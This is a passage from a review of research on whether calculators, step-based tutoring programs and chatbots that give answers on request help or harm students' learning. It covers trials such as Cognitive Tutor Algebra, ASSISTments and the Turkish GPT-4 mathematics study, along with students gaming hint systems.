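Loveless also objects to how people use the trials. Fewer than a fifth of the studies in Ellington's 2003 article included students in fourth grade or below, when schools teach basic arithmetic. A reassuring average that comes mainly from teenagers is a poor guide to whether a seven-year-old should have a calculator. Ellington's recommendation for young children is similarly cautious, so the two disagree less than the wider argument about calculators suggests.

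### What schools did

The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, the main American association of mathematics teachers, first backed calculators in 1974, before there was much research. In 1980 it urged schools to introduce them "at the earliest grade practicable". It still considered computational skills necessary, as *Using Calculators in Pre College Education* (1981) notes, but wanted teachers to use calculators at all levels. In its 1989 standards, it recommended calculators from kindergarten to fourth grade and called for less emphasis on written computation. By 2000, Loveless reports, every state except California and Massachusetts had based its standards on the council's.

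The National Research Council went further in a 1990 report that Loveless quotes, which called for calculator lessons to replace most written drills from kindergarten onwards. The trials could not justify this, because they had mostly tested calculators alongside those drills and included hardly any children that young.

Teachers were slower to change, and in the early 1980s fewer than 20 per cent of elementary teachers and 36 per cent of high-school teachers let students use calculators in mathematics lessons. Surveys that Loveless cites found that professors of education wanted more calculator use, teachers wanted less, and most of the public wanted none for young children. The council softened its language in 2000, when it said that students should be able to compute fluently with whole numbers by the end of fifth grade. In 2004 Minnesota added seven computation questions to its basic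 skills test and banned calculators for those questions.

Until 2013, England's tests for 11-year-olds included one written paper on which pupils could use calculators. From 2014, the government banned calculators in the tests. Elizabeth Truss, then an education minister, argued that children should be confident with written methods and times tables before using calculators. The change gave schools a strong reason to practise written arithmetic, though it did not stop teachers from using calculators in lessons.

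It is hard to tell what difference removing the calculator paper made. In TIMSS, an international mathematics test, the average score of English pupils aged nine and ten rose from 542 in 2011 to 556 in 2019. But England also introduced a new national curriculum with more demanding arithmetic in 2014 and a separate arithmetic paper in 2016. All of these changes applied across the country, so there were no similar English schools that still had the calculator paper to compare against.

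## Trials and usage records of tutoring systems

Tutoring programs can give students answers, as calculators do, but a student usually has to ask for help several times before seeing one. Schools have used these programs to teach algebra and geometry since the 1990s, and researchers have tested some on thousands of students. The programs record every entry, hint request and pause, so researchers can study how students use the help as well as their scores on end-of-year tests.

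### One equation in a tutoring program

The best-known programs for school mathematics are the Cognitive Tutors, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Each one breaks a problem into steps and checks every step as the student enters it. A wrong entry turns red, as *Responding to Problem Behaviors in Cognitive Tutors* describes.

A student solving 5x − 4 = 2x + 11 might subtract 2x from both sides and correctly enter 3x − 4 = 11. Suppose they then subtract 4 instead of adding it and enter 3x = 7, which turns red. They can try again or ask for a hint. The first hint might ask how to get 3x by itself, and the second might point out that adding 4 undoes subtracting 4. The last hint tells them to add 4 to both sides and enter 3x = 15. The student types this in and moves on to the next step.

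The last hint gives the answer to only one step, but a student who asks for it at every step ends up with a worked solution to the whole problem. The program credits a student with a skill only when they get a step right on the first try, so someone who needed the last hint gets more problems of the same kind and is supposed to move on only after mastering them.

Simpler programs check only the final answer. The student works on paper, enters x = 7/3 and learns that it is wrong. The program may offer hints, but it can't identify which line contains the mistake. Researchers call these programs answer-based and programs like the Cognitive Tutors step-based. Substep-based programs also ask about the reasoning behind a step, such as why the student added 4.

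### Checking the answer or checking the steps

Researchers used to assume that the more closely a tutor follows a student's work, the more the student learns. In 2011 Kurt VanLehn reviewed experiments that compared tutoring with teaching the same material without a tutor. The table's second column gives the benefits researchers commonly expected, and the third gives VanLehn's averages, as reported by the Penn Center for Learning Analytics in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*.

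| Kind of tutoring | Expected benefit | Average benefit found |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based programs | 0.3 SD | 0.31 SD |
| Step-based programs | 1 SD | 0.76 SD |
| Human tutors | 2 SD | 0.79 SD |

Step-based tutoring programs did about as well as human tutors, who were much less effective than their reputation suggested. Tutoring in finer detail than single steps brought no further benefit, a pattern that VanLehn (2011) calls the interaction plateau in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*.

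The large difference was between systems that check only the answer and systems that check each step. A student told at once that 3x = 7 is wrong knows where to look, while one told only that x = 7/3 is wrong has to search every line and may prefer to ask for the answer. But the averages combine experiments with different subjects, students and tests, which may account for some of the difference.

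*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) reports a median benefit of 0.66 SD across 50 evaluations, but the benefit depended heavily on whether students took a standardised test or one that the evaluators had developed locally. Tests that closely match the teaching tend to show larger gains.

### Cognitive Tutor Algebra in its first and second years

John Pane and colleagues at RAND ran a much larger trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, published in 2014, in 73 high schools and 74 middle schools across seven US states. They randomly chose which schools would adopt the program, and the others kept their existing algebra courses. Students in the schools that adopted it were meant to use the software two days a week and spend the other three in lessons with a teacher and a textbook, according to *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026), a review by the What Works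 Clearinghouse, the US government's service for judging education research.

The trial ran for two years, with new students each year. In the first year, students at schools with the program scored no higher on a standardised algebra test than students at the other schools. In the second year, high-school students with the program scored about 0.2 SD higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 58th percentile. These figures come from *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, a summary by the trial's funder, the Institute of Education Sciences.

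*The Role of Mastery Learning in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2017) reports middle-school estimates of −0.03 SD (±0.2) in the first year and 0.19 SD (±0.3) in the second. The second estimate is about as large as the one for high schools, but it is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. When the What Works Clearinghouse combined middle and high schools, it found no significant difference in either year.

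Students in the trial's second year had not used the program for longer than those in its first year, so the improvement probably came from something about the schools. The Christensen Institute, a think tank, notes that the researchers could only speculate about the reason. Their guess concerned how teachers had run their lessons in the first year. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (2018), which uses the software's records from the trial, reports that students often moved on without having mastered a topic, and did so more often in the second year, so the improvement did not come from students following the program more faithfully.

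Other trials of mathematics software have been less encouraging. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (2009) reports a federal trial of several algebra products. Students who used them for a year got 37.3 per cent of the test questions right, while other students got 38.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The What Works Clearinghouse (2016) rated the effects of the Cognitive Tutor for geometry as potentially negative, based on one study of 669 students.

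In these trials, students who could get answers on request generally did about as well as other students when working without the software, and in one case better. This is some evidence that the last hint doesn't ruin a course. But the algebra schools also got new textbooks, four days of teacher training and a different weekly routine, so the effect of the hints can't be separated from the effects of these changes. The hints might have done harm that the rest of the course made up for.

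### Homework with immediate feedback

ASSISTments is a free online program for mathematics homework. Students enter their answers, find out immediately whether they are right, and can ask for hints. The next morning, the teacher has a report showing which questions the class had trouble with, and can spend the lesson on those.

*Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement* (Roschelle, Feng and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial in Maine that randomly assigned 43 schools with 2,850 seventh-graders to use an online homework program or continue their usual homework. Students given the program scored 0.18 SD higher on a standardised test, according to a summary by ASU Prep Digital, an online school. Roschelle and colleagues reported that the students who had been weakest in mathematics gained the most.

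Maine was an unusually good place for the program, since the state had given every middle-school student a laptop years earlier. The US Department of Education therefore paid for a second trial in North Carolina. Researchers matched 63 schools into pairs with similar students and randomly picked one school from each pair to use the program, according to the Overdeck Family Foundation's *Long-Term Effects of an Online Math Tool on U.S. Adolescents’ Achievement*. Teachers had a year to get used to it before the study year, 2019–20. The pandemic then closed the schools, so the researchers could not give the test they had planned for that spring.

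The Hechinger Report's *The value of one size fits all math homework* describes how funding from a private foundation, Arnold Ventures, saved the study. The foundation had already agreed to pay for another year to see whether any benefit lasted, so the researchers could use the state mathematics test that students took at the end of eighth grade, a year after they had stopped using the program. Students from the ASSISTments schools were still ahead, by about 31 per cent of what an eighth-grader normally gains in a year, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Replication Randomized Controlled Trial (RCT) of ASSISTments*. If students gain about 0.3 SD in that year, the lead was about 0.1 SD.

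Few studies of tools that give help have tested students so long afterwards. *Technology-Based Support Shows Promising Long-Term Impact on Math Learning* (What Works Clearinghouse, 2025) reports that this one included 5,991 students. Those who used the program were 0.1 SD ahead after a year, so it's unlikely that it only helped them get their homework right. The reports to teachers may have produced most of the gain, though, since they let teachers go over what the class had misunderstood. The comparison group also did homework without immediate feedback. Both trials therefore show that feedback, hints and reports together can improve learning, but not that students benefit from being able to see the answer.

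### Clicking through the hints

Designers of tutoring systems wrote hints in stages so that students would get only as much help as they needed. Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger (2000) studied records from a Cognitive Tutor for geometry to see whether students used the hints that way. Students tended to ignore the general hints and go straight to the most specific ones. They often waited too long to ask for help, even after several mistakes, and hardly ever opened the program's glossary of geometry rules.

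Students often ask for one hint after another too fast to read them. In a later study by Aleven and colleagues, such requests made up 30 per cent of students' actions in the program, according to *The Help Tutor* by Roll, Aleven and McLaren.

Ryan Baker and colleagues later studied students who were "gaming the system", which means getting correct answers and moving on by exploiting the way the software works, without thinking about the mathematics. A student might click through to the last hint, or type 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the program accepts one. For *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues watched 70 students aged about 12 to 14 as they used a program on scatterplots for two class periods. An observer looked at each student for 20 seconds at a time, in a fixed order, while pretending to look at someone else.

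The students' average score rose from 40 per cent before they used the program to 71 per cent afterwards. They spent about 3 per cent of their time gaming, and the observers saw 24 per cent of them do it at least once. Students who gamed more had lower final scores, with a correlation of −0.38 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Chatting about other things took up 11 per cent of the students' time, but its correlation with final scores was weaker, at −0.19, and could have been due to chance.

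The students who gamed most also knew least at the start, so Baker and colleagues compared them with others who had started equally low.

| Students | Number | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming in more than 10% of observations | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, with similarly low starting scores | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| All students never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |

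Eight students ended up 24 points behind others who had apparently started at the same level, but a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The observers looked at each student only about eight times, so a single 20-second observation could put someone in the top row. When students score 7 or 8 per cent, the test can't distinguish those who are close to understanding from those who understand nothing.

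It isn't clear from the records why students gamed the system. Heavy gamers spent about as much time on other distractions as everyone else, so they weren't simply bored. Baker and colleagues suggest that they may have cared more about finishing than about learning, in which case they would also have learned less from the steps they did honestly. Or they may have gamed on the steps they found hardest. A few minutes of gaming could then do a lot of harm, because those were the steps they most needed to learn.

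The requirement to master each skill doesn't always stop students from getting through this way, because the program eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, and teachers sometimes move students on so that they don't fall too far behind the class. Some designers have removed the last hint or made students wait between hints. In 2004 nobody had shown that this improved learning, and Baker and colleagues worried that students would find a way round each new obstacle, while the obstacles would slow down the majority who used the help sensibly.

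### Stopping to read the last hint

In many tutoring programs, the last hint is the closest thing to a worked solution. A beginner who clicks past "How could you get 3x by itself?" to reach "Add 4 to both sides" may want an example to learn from. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, tried to distinguish these students from those who only wanted to get past the step.

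Shih and colleagues used records from an experiment with the geometry program to estimate how long each student spent thinking about a last hint, both before and after typing in the answer. Suppose a student takes 9 seconds to enter the answer after reading the hint, and typing takes 1 second, which leaves 8 seconds of thinking. If the student then takes 7 seconds on the next step, but usually takes 5 on steps that don't follow a last hint, the extra 2 seconds probably went on thinking back over the hint, for a total of 10 seconds. The researchers used each student's median times so that a few long interruptions, such as a chat with a neighbour, wouldn't distort the result.

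Students who spent longer thinking about last hints learned more. The correlation between thinking time and improvement was 0.48 among 18 students who used the ordinary version of the program, and 0.41 among another 19 who also had to name the geometry rule behind each answer. Thinking time had almost no relationship with scores before the lessons, so it wasn't just a sign of who already knew more. Total time on the program predicted improvement less well.

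With 18 students, a correlation of 0.48 could reflect a true value anywhere from just above 0 to nearly 0.8. The students also chose how long to spend on a hint, so those who stopped to think may be careful students who would have learned more under any conditions. Telling a hurried student to wait ten seconds wouldn't necessarily make them think for that long. Having to name the rule behind each answer didn't make students spend noticeably longer on the last hints.

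This result is consistent with the findings on gaming, because Baker's observers counted only rapid use of help. Both studies suggest that what students do with the last hint matters more than whether they reach it. Similarly, in laboratory work on worked solutions, students learned more if they explained the steps to themselves.

### Needing help and being harmed by it

Students ask for help when they are stuck, and students who are often stuck usually do badly on tests. Usage records will therefore tend to show that students who see more answers learn less, even if the answers help them. In an invented example, a trial randomly assigns students to use a tutoring program or not, and half of the students would ask for many hints if they could.

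| Invented average scores on an unaided test | With the program | Without it | Effect of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who ask for many hints | 45 | 38 | +7 |
| Students who ask for few | 70 | 67 | +3 |

Usage records cover only students who had the program. In these records, heavy hint users would score 25 points below the others, which looks like harm even though the program helped those students most. Adjusting for earlier test scores reduces the problem but can't remove differences that the earlier test didn't measure, such as confidence or patience. The "Without it" column is hard to fill in because students without the program never had a chance to ask for hints.

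Adam Sales and John Pane faced this difficulty with the records from the Cognitive Tutor Algebra trial. In *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* (2018), they used three methods to study the effect of hints. The first compared students within the schools that had the program, and those who asked for more hints did worse than similar students who asked for fewer. The second estimated how much of the program's overall effect came from hints, and it also suggested that hints lowered scores.

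For the third analysis, they used students' earlier scores and other characteristics to predict which students at the comparison schools would have asked for many hints if they had had the program. They could then estimate the program's effect separately for likely heavy and light hint users, as in the invented table. This time, the program seemed, if anything, to help the heavy users more.

The third analysis measures something different from the first two, so the results need not conflict. The first two estimate the effect of the hints, and depend on the assumption that students who ask for many hints are otherwise like those who ask for few. The third measures which students benefit from the whole program, including the checking of steps and the extra practice. Weak students could gain most from the program and still learn slightly less than they would have if they hadn't clicked through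 its hints. The finding from Maine that the weakest students gained most from ASSISTments is also compatible with this.

Changing only the help students receive isolates its effect. Inventado and colleagues randomly assigned students doing online mathematics problems to one of two kinds of help on the first three problems. One group could ask for a series of increasingly specific hints, while the other could see only the last hint, which included the answer. The students with the full series did no better and took significantly longer to finish. The difference in help lasted for only three problems, after which both groups could use all the hints. Still, the result suggests that a carefully written series of hints isn't necessarily better than showing the answer to students who ask for it.

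### Teaching students to ask for help

If students learn less because they misuse hints, teaching them to use hints well should improve their learning. Ido Roll, Aleven and colleagues tested this with the Help Tutor, an addition to the geometry program that gave students feedback on how they asked for help. For example, it could prompt students who were racing through the hints to slow down and read them, or prompt students to ask for a hint after repeated mistakes.

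Roll, Aleven and colleagues (2011), in *Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system*, report two studies. In the first, with 58 students, those with the Help Tutor made fewer mistakes in asking for help while they used it. In the second, the researchers added lessons on when to ask for help and exercises in which students judged their own ability. The improvement lasted into the following month, after the Help Tutor was switched off.

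However, the students did not learn more geometry. After the version with lessons, they knew more about how they should ask for help, but they were no better at asking for it on paper. *When Students Should Seek Help* reports that other attempts to improve how students use help in tutoring programs also failed to increase what they learned about the subject itself.

This is some of the best evidence against blaming poor results on hint abuse, since the researchers changed how students used hints without changing how much they learned. But with 58 students in two groups, the study was likely to detect an effect only if it was very large, around 0.7 SD. The change in behaviour may also have been too small to matter, or students may have read the hints for longer without thinking harder about them.

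The advice could also have been wrong. *When Students Should Seek Help* suggests that the attempts may have failed because researchers hadn't worked out when students need help. The Help Tutor encouraged students to ask for a hint on steps they were unlikely to know, and a later analysis by Roll, Baker and colleagues (2014) cast doubt on that advice. In records from 38 high-school students over two months, overusing help was associated with less learning. But on steps where students had little skill, those who kept trying, even unsuccessfully, tended to do better on later steps of the same kind than those who asked for a hint.

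In these usage records, students who keep trying get better results. This is the opposite of what cognitive load theory predicts for beginners, and closer to the research on impasses, in which students learn more from an explanation after getting stuck. But students who keep trying may be more determined, or may know more than the program has estimated, so the records can't show that trying caused the better results.

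In their 2016 review, *Help Helps, But Only So Much*, Aleven, Roll and colleagues concluded that help on request in tutoring programs probably does improve learning, though only modestly, and that the best way to use it depends on the student's skill and the kind of step they are working on. They no longer thought that one set of rules for asking for help would suit everyone.

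## Randomised trials of chatbots that answer on request

A chatbot such as ChatGPT will write out a full solution the first time a student asks, whereas a tutoring program usually gives hints first. Several research teams have randomly assigned people to work with or without a chatbot and then tested everyone without it. Some found that the chatbot did harm, and others found that it helped.

### Four mathematics lessons in Turkey

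*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the best-known trial. The trial compared three ways of practising mathematics among nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11 at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023.

Each class had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15 per cent of the semester's mathematics. The teacher went over a topic and solved examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

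The groups differed only in how they practised. The control group had textbooks and notes but no laptops. A second group had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The third had "GPT Tutor", which looked the same but had been given a correct solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes and instructions never to give the full solution. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reproduces the instructions for a problem about finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student had made no progress, GPT Tutor was to start by asking what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

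The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to the three groups. The main analysis covers the 839 students in ordinary classes, where the school had already placed students at random. It leaves out the honours classes because placement there was not random. The table shows the control group's average scores and, for the other two groups, those averages plus the estimated effects.

| Average score, out of 100 | Books and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
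|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| Exam, without help | 32 | 27 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor by 127 per cent. On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, while those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as the control group.

The 17 per cent loss is relative to a low score, so it amounts to 5.4 marks out of 100, or about 0.19 SD. The data are consistent with a true loss of about 1 to 10 marks. The simpler comparison that the researchers had committed to in advance gave a loss of 3.5 marks, or 11 per cent. The exam came straight after practice, so the trial can't show whether the loss lasted.

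GPT Base narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students during practice, but not on the exam. The exam loss was about as large for students with good grades the previous year as for those with poor grades. This trial therefore gives little support to theories that predict different effects for beginners and more advanced students, although the previous year's grades are a rough measure of what a student knew about each topic.

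### Wrong answers and copied answers

GPT-4 was often wrong in 2023. The researchers asked GPT Base the students' most common question, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51 per cent of the time, used a wrong method in 42 per cent of its replies and made an arithmetic error in 8 per cent.

Bastani and colleagues tested whether students did badly on the exam because the chatbot had taught them wrong methods. They compared problems that the chatbot often got wrong with problems that it usually got right. Its errors lowered students' practice scores, but wrong methods had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. Students also seemed to miss arithmetic slips as often as wrong methods, although the slips should have been easier to spot. The researchers concluded that students were copying the answers without following the reasoning.

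The chat records support this. In the fourth session, 36 per cent of students' first messages to GPT Base asked for the answer and another 26 per cent repeated the question. Only 9 per cent asked for help solving it. At first, students with GPT Tutor also pasted in questions, but by the fourth session their most common first message was an attempted answer, at 24 per cent.

The evidence that the errors did no lasting damage is weaker than the evidence of copying. On problems that GPT Base always got right, the estimated exam loss was about 3.5 marks, which could be due to chance. On the same problems, GPT Base raised practice scores about as much as GPT Tutor did, so much of GPT Tutor's advantage in practice scores probably came from having the right answers. The trial doesn't show how much of GPT Tutor's better exam result came from giving hints and how much from being correct.

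Students were mostly unaware of these effects. Those with GPT Base rated their learning and exam performance no lower than the control group rated theirs. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better, although they had not. Both groups were also willing to give up more exam time than the control group to have the AI, about two minutes more for GPT Base and nearly four more for GPT Tutor. Participants in the alphabet-arithmetic experiment had misjudged a calculator in much the same way.

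### Giving up after ten minutes of help

A chatbot that is always right can also leave people doing worse on their own. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, from simple ones like 5/6 − 1/3 up to three-step calculations. Half of them had an assistant based on GPT-5 that was given the solutions in advance, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, with no penalty for skipping or for a wrong answer.

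In the second experiment, participants took a short test before practising, and in the third they answered reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, a US college admissions test. Each experiment took about 15 minutes, and participants had help for around ten of them.

| Last three questions, without AI | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
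|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In all three experiments, people who had just had access to the AI solved fewer problems. They also skipped more, though in the second experiment that difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass that threshold without knowing any fractions. As a result, they dropped 25 per cent of the control group and only 3 per cent of the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. The second experiment based exclusions on a test taken before practice, and the effect shrank from −0.42 SD to −0.19 SD. The better estimate for fractions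 is −0.19 SD.

It is also unclear whether the participants had learned less or were just trying less hard. In both fraction experiments, extra skipped problems accounted for about half of the shortfall in solved problems, and extra wrong answers for the other half. Participants earned the same fee however well they did, and someone who has just lost an assistant may not see why they should add fractions by hand. A student with an exam to pass has more reason to keep going. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast help changes people's sense of how long a problem ought to take. That would be worrying if it lasted, but they tested people only within minutes of removing the AI.

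In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and these people solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group's 77 per cent. This does not show that asking for answers harms learning or that asking for hints is harmless, because the groups may have differed from the start. People who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89 per cent, even though they had practised alone, like the control group. The most likely reason is that they were more able or more determined than average, although their scores on the short test beforehand were not significantly better. Those who asked for answers may have been less able or less determined.

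### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code) with or without an AI assistant. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the developers who had used AI scored 17 per cent lower (0.74 SD) on a later test without it, and did not finish the task significantly faster. With so few people, the true gap in scores could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD.

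Developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, while those who asked it to explain the code it had written did better. As in the fractions experiment, the developers chose how to use the AI.

Other studies of people at work are more mixed. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a trial by David Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. This looks like the reverse of what cognitive load theory predicts, which is that less experienced people gain more from such help. Senior lawyers may be better able to judge a draft and learn from it.

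### Thirty-five minutes on an unfamiliar topic

Contractor and Reyes also ran their own experiment, and its results favoured AI. They recruited 211 undergraduates at Middlebury, a selective American college, and gave each one an unfamiliar topic: blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about it and write an essay of about 500 words. One group could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open in a browser tab. The other could use Google, Wikipedia and the library's website, but no AI. Both groups had the same short introductory text.

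Right afterwards, everyone answered five multiple-choice questions without help. About a week later, 97 per cent came back, answered ten more questions and wrote a new essay on the same topic, again without help. They had not known that these later tests were coming.

| Measure | Without AI | Difference with AI allowed | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | 56.3% correct | +7.2 points | +0.28 SD |
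| Test a week later | 50.0% correct | +3.9 points | +0.21 SD |
| First essay, written with AI if allowed | 5.5 out of 10 | +0.45 | +0.34 SD |
| Second essay, written a week later without AI | 4.5 out of 10 | +0.33 | +0.24 SD |

About a third of the students allowed to use ChatGPT never did, so these figures are averages over users and non-users. Among students who used it only because they were allowed to, the estimated gains on the two tests were 0.41 and 0.30 SD.

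The gains measured a week later are uncertain. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a test-score gap of at least 0.21 SD about seven times in a hundred, and a gap at least as large as the one on the second essay about eight times in a hundred. The immediate gain is statistically stronger, but cheating may explain part of it. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules by looking things up during the test, and excluding everyone who admitted doing so cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody reported cheating on the test a week later.

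Contractor and Reyes call the effect large compared with Kraft's median of 0.10 SD. But that median is for broad standardised tests, while this test had five questions, written by the researchers, on the topic students had just read about.

Nearly everyone used the full time, so longer study does not explain why the students with AI learned more. The share of time they spent writing was about 5 percentage points lower, and the share they spent reading and searching was about 4 points higher. They also enjoyed the task slightly more.

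### Getting an explanation or getting an essay

A research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sorted the students by how they used it. Forty-six worked with the AI, mainly by asking it to explain things, seven had it do the work for them, and 20 did both.

The seven submitted essays 1.5 SD better than the control group's and did slightly better on the first test. A week later, their unaided essays were 0.14 SD below the control group's and their test scores were 0.24 SD below. Students who had used the AI for explanations were still 0.24 SD ahead on the test.

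Only seven students were classed as having the AI write their essay, which is too few to tell whether this does any harm. The data are consistent with a true effect on the later test anywhere from about −1 SD to +0.5 SD. The classification was also partly a matter of judgement, and a language model that classified the same conversations put 18 students in this group. The stronger finding is that the essay advantage disappeared, falling by 1.64 SD in a week, but this is unsurprising because software classed 86 per cent of the text of the original essays as AI-written.

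Contractor and Reyes explain their results with a model in which students divide their effort between research, meaning reading and searching, and writing. In words, it says:

knowledge = a × research effort + b × writing effort

essay quality = writing effort + c × knowledge

Here a and b are how much a student learns from each kind of effort, and c is how much their knowledge improves the essay. Students care about both knowledge and the essay. Each extra unit of effort is harder for them than the last, so they stop when the next unit isn't worth it.

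Suppose that a, b and c are all 1, that a unit of knowledge and a unit of essay quality are each worth 1 to the student, and that the burden of the next unit of effort on a task equals the effort already put into it. A unit of research produces a unit of knowledge, which is worth 1 for its own sake and another 1 because it improves the essay, so the student does 2 units of research. A unit of writing is worth 3 because it also improves the essay directly, so the student does 3 units of writing. Their knowledge is 2 + 3 = 5.

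A chatbot that explains things well makes research more productive. If it raises a from 1 to 1.5, each unit of research is worth 3, and the student does more of it. But a student who has the chatbot write the essay no longer needs knowledge or writing practice to get a good one, and so has no reason to work except to learn.

| Invented example | Research effort | Writing effort | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
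| No AI | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| AI explains, student writes the essay | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| AI explains and writes the essay | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |

In this example, a student who delegates the essay to AI learns less than a student with no AI, even though the AI makes the first student's reading 50% more productive. The chatbot would have to double the return to research for the two students to learn the same amount.

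Delegating can still be tempting. With these numbers, a student who uses the AI only for explanations writes an essay of quality 10.5, but would let the AI write the essay if it could reach a quality of about 7.4, because that saves effort. Students are less tempted if they value knowledge more or learn more from the AI's explanations. Better chatbots could therefore make delegating more or less tempting, since they both write better essays and explain better.

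The researchers built the model to explain results they already had, so the fit is not independent evidence for it. The model also leaves out forgetting, and therefore any benefit from having to recall things. It does suggest why the Turkish and American trials had different results. GPT Base could solve the practice problems for students, which counted towards their grades, and the exam tested the same skill. At Middlebury, the chatbot could write the essay, but the test asked about facts that students could learn from the chatbot's explanations, which most users asked for. The Middlebury students were also older and had strong academic records, and the subject was different, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

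Students' beliefs about AI's effect were more accurate in this trial, at least among those who had used it. They guessed that it had raised their scores on the later test by 3.0 percentage points, and the actual gain was 3.9. Students who had worked without it guessed that it would have added 25.5 points.

### Chatbots and search engines

The control group at Middlebury could search the web, so the trial also shows what ChatGPT adds for students who already have Google. A study in PNAS Nexus compared the two more directly and reached the opposite conclusion. According to Landymore's article *Machine "Learning"* on the news site Futurism, the study found that people who learned about a topic from a chatbot's summary tended to know it less deeply than people who used a Google search.

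The researchers judged depth of knowledge partly from advice that participants wrote on the topic. In PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, they say that chatbot users wrote shorter and more generic advice. The chatbot may have shown them a narrower range of information. The researchers therefore ran one experiment in which both groups saw the same facts, and another in which everyone used Google but some saw ordinary links and others an AI-written summary. People who read the summaries still ended up with shallower knowledge.

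This fits the generation effect, because people who read several web pages have to select and combine the information themselves, whereas a summary has already combined it for them. But *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* (Science News Explores) reports that the people who searched the web also cared more about what they had learned. They may have written longer advice because they were more interested, and a multiple-choice test might have shown a smaller difference.

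The Middlebury students could also combine ChatGPT with other sources, and they were given an introductory text and had to write an essay. Writing about a summary may make up for some of the thinking that the summary saves. *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?* (2024), an older study, compared chatbots, search engines and books among 92 students. Those with stronger academic records learned more whichever tool they used.

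### An average of 14 trials

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other randomised studies that compared students who studied with and without AI on a test taken without it. The average effect was +0.19 SD, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.08 to 0.29. This is the best available summary of whether AI tools help students learn, but it is too broad to show the effect of chatbots that give answers on request.

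Several of the 14 studies tested lessons in which a teacher guided the use of AI, or tutors that hold back answers. The table shows only groups that, according to Contractor and Reyes, had fairly free use of a chatbot or code generator.

| What students learned | Tool | Comparison | Students in the trial | Effect on the unaided test (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Turkish high school | GPT Base | Books and notes | 839 | −0.19 |
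| Java programming, Munich | ChatGPT | No AI | 275 | −0.01 |
| Esperanto, Nottingham | ChatGPT | Web browsing | 572 | +0.04 |
| Construction engineering | AI assistant | Lecture slides | 95 | +0.09 |
| Microeconomics, Berlin | GPT-4 tutor based on the textbook | Textbook | 334 | +0.34 |
| Python programming, Germany | ChatGPT | No AI | 107 and 69 | +0.25 and +0.42 |
| Python programming, ages 10 to 17 | Codex, a code generator | No AI | 69 | −0.05 at once, +0.41 a week later |
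| Children's heart disease, Chinese interns | ChatGPT with teaching | Bedside teaching | 77 | −0.07 |
| Orthopaedics, Chinese medical students | ChatGPT | Other internet sources | 110 | +0.40 |
| Radiation biology, dental students in Cyprus | ChatGPT | Literature search | 70 | +0.52 |
| Dental procedures, Wuhan | ChatGPT and videos | The same videos | 187 | +0.67 |

The interval of 0.08 to 0.29 describes the uncertainty about the average effect, and individual trials fall well outside it. Most of the large gains come from small trials. In the Esperanto trial, ChatGPT made almost no difference to test scores, and students who had it attempted fewer practice questions. Children learning Python did 1.67 SD better than the others while they had Codex, but about the same straight afterwards. Their lead a week later was only marginally significant.

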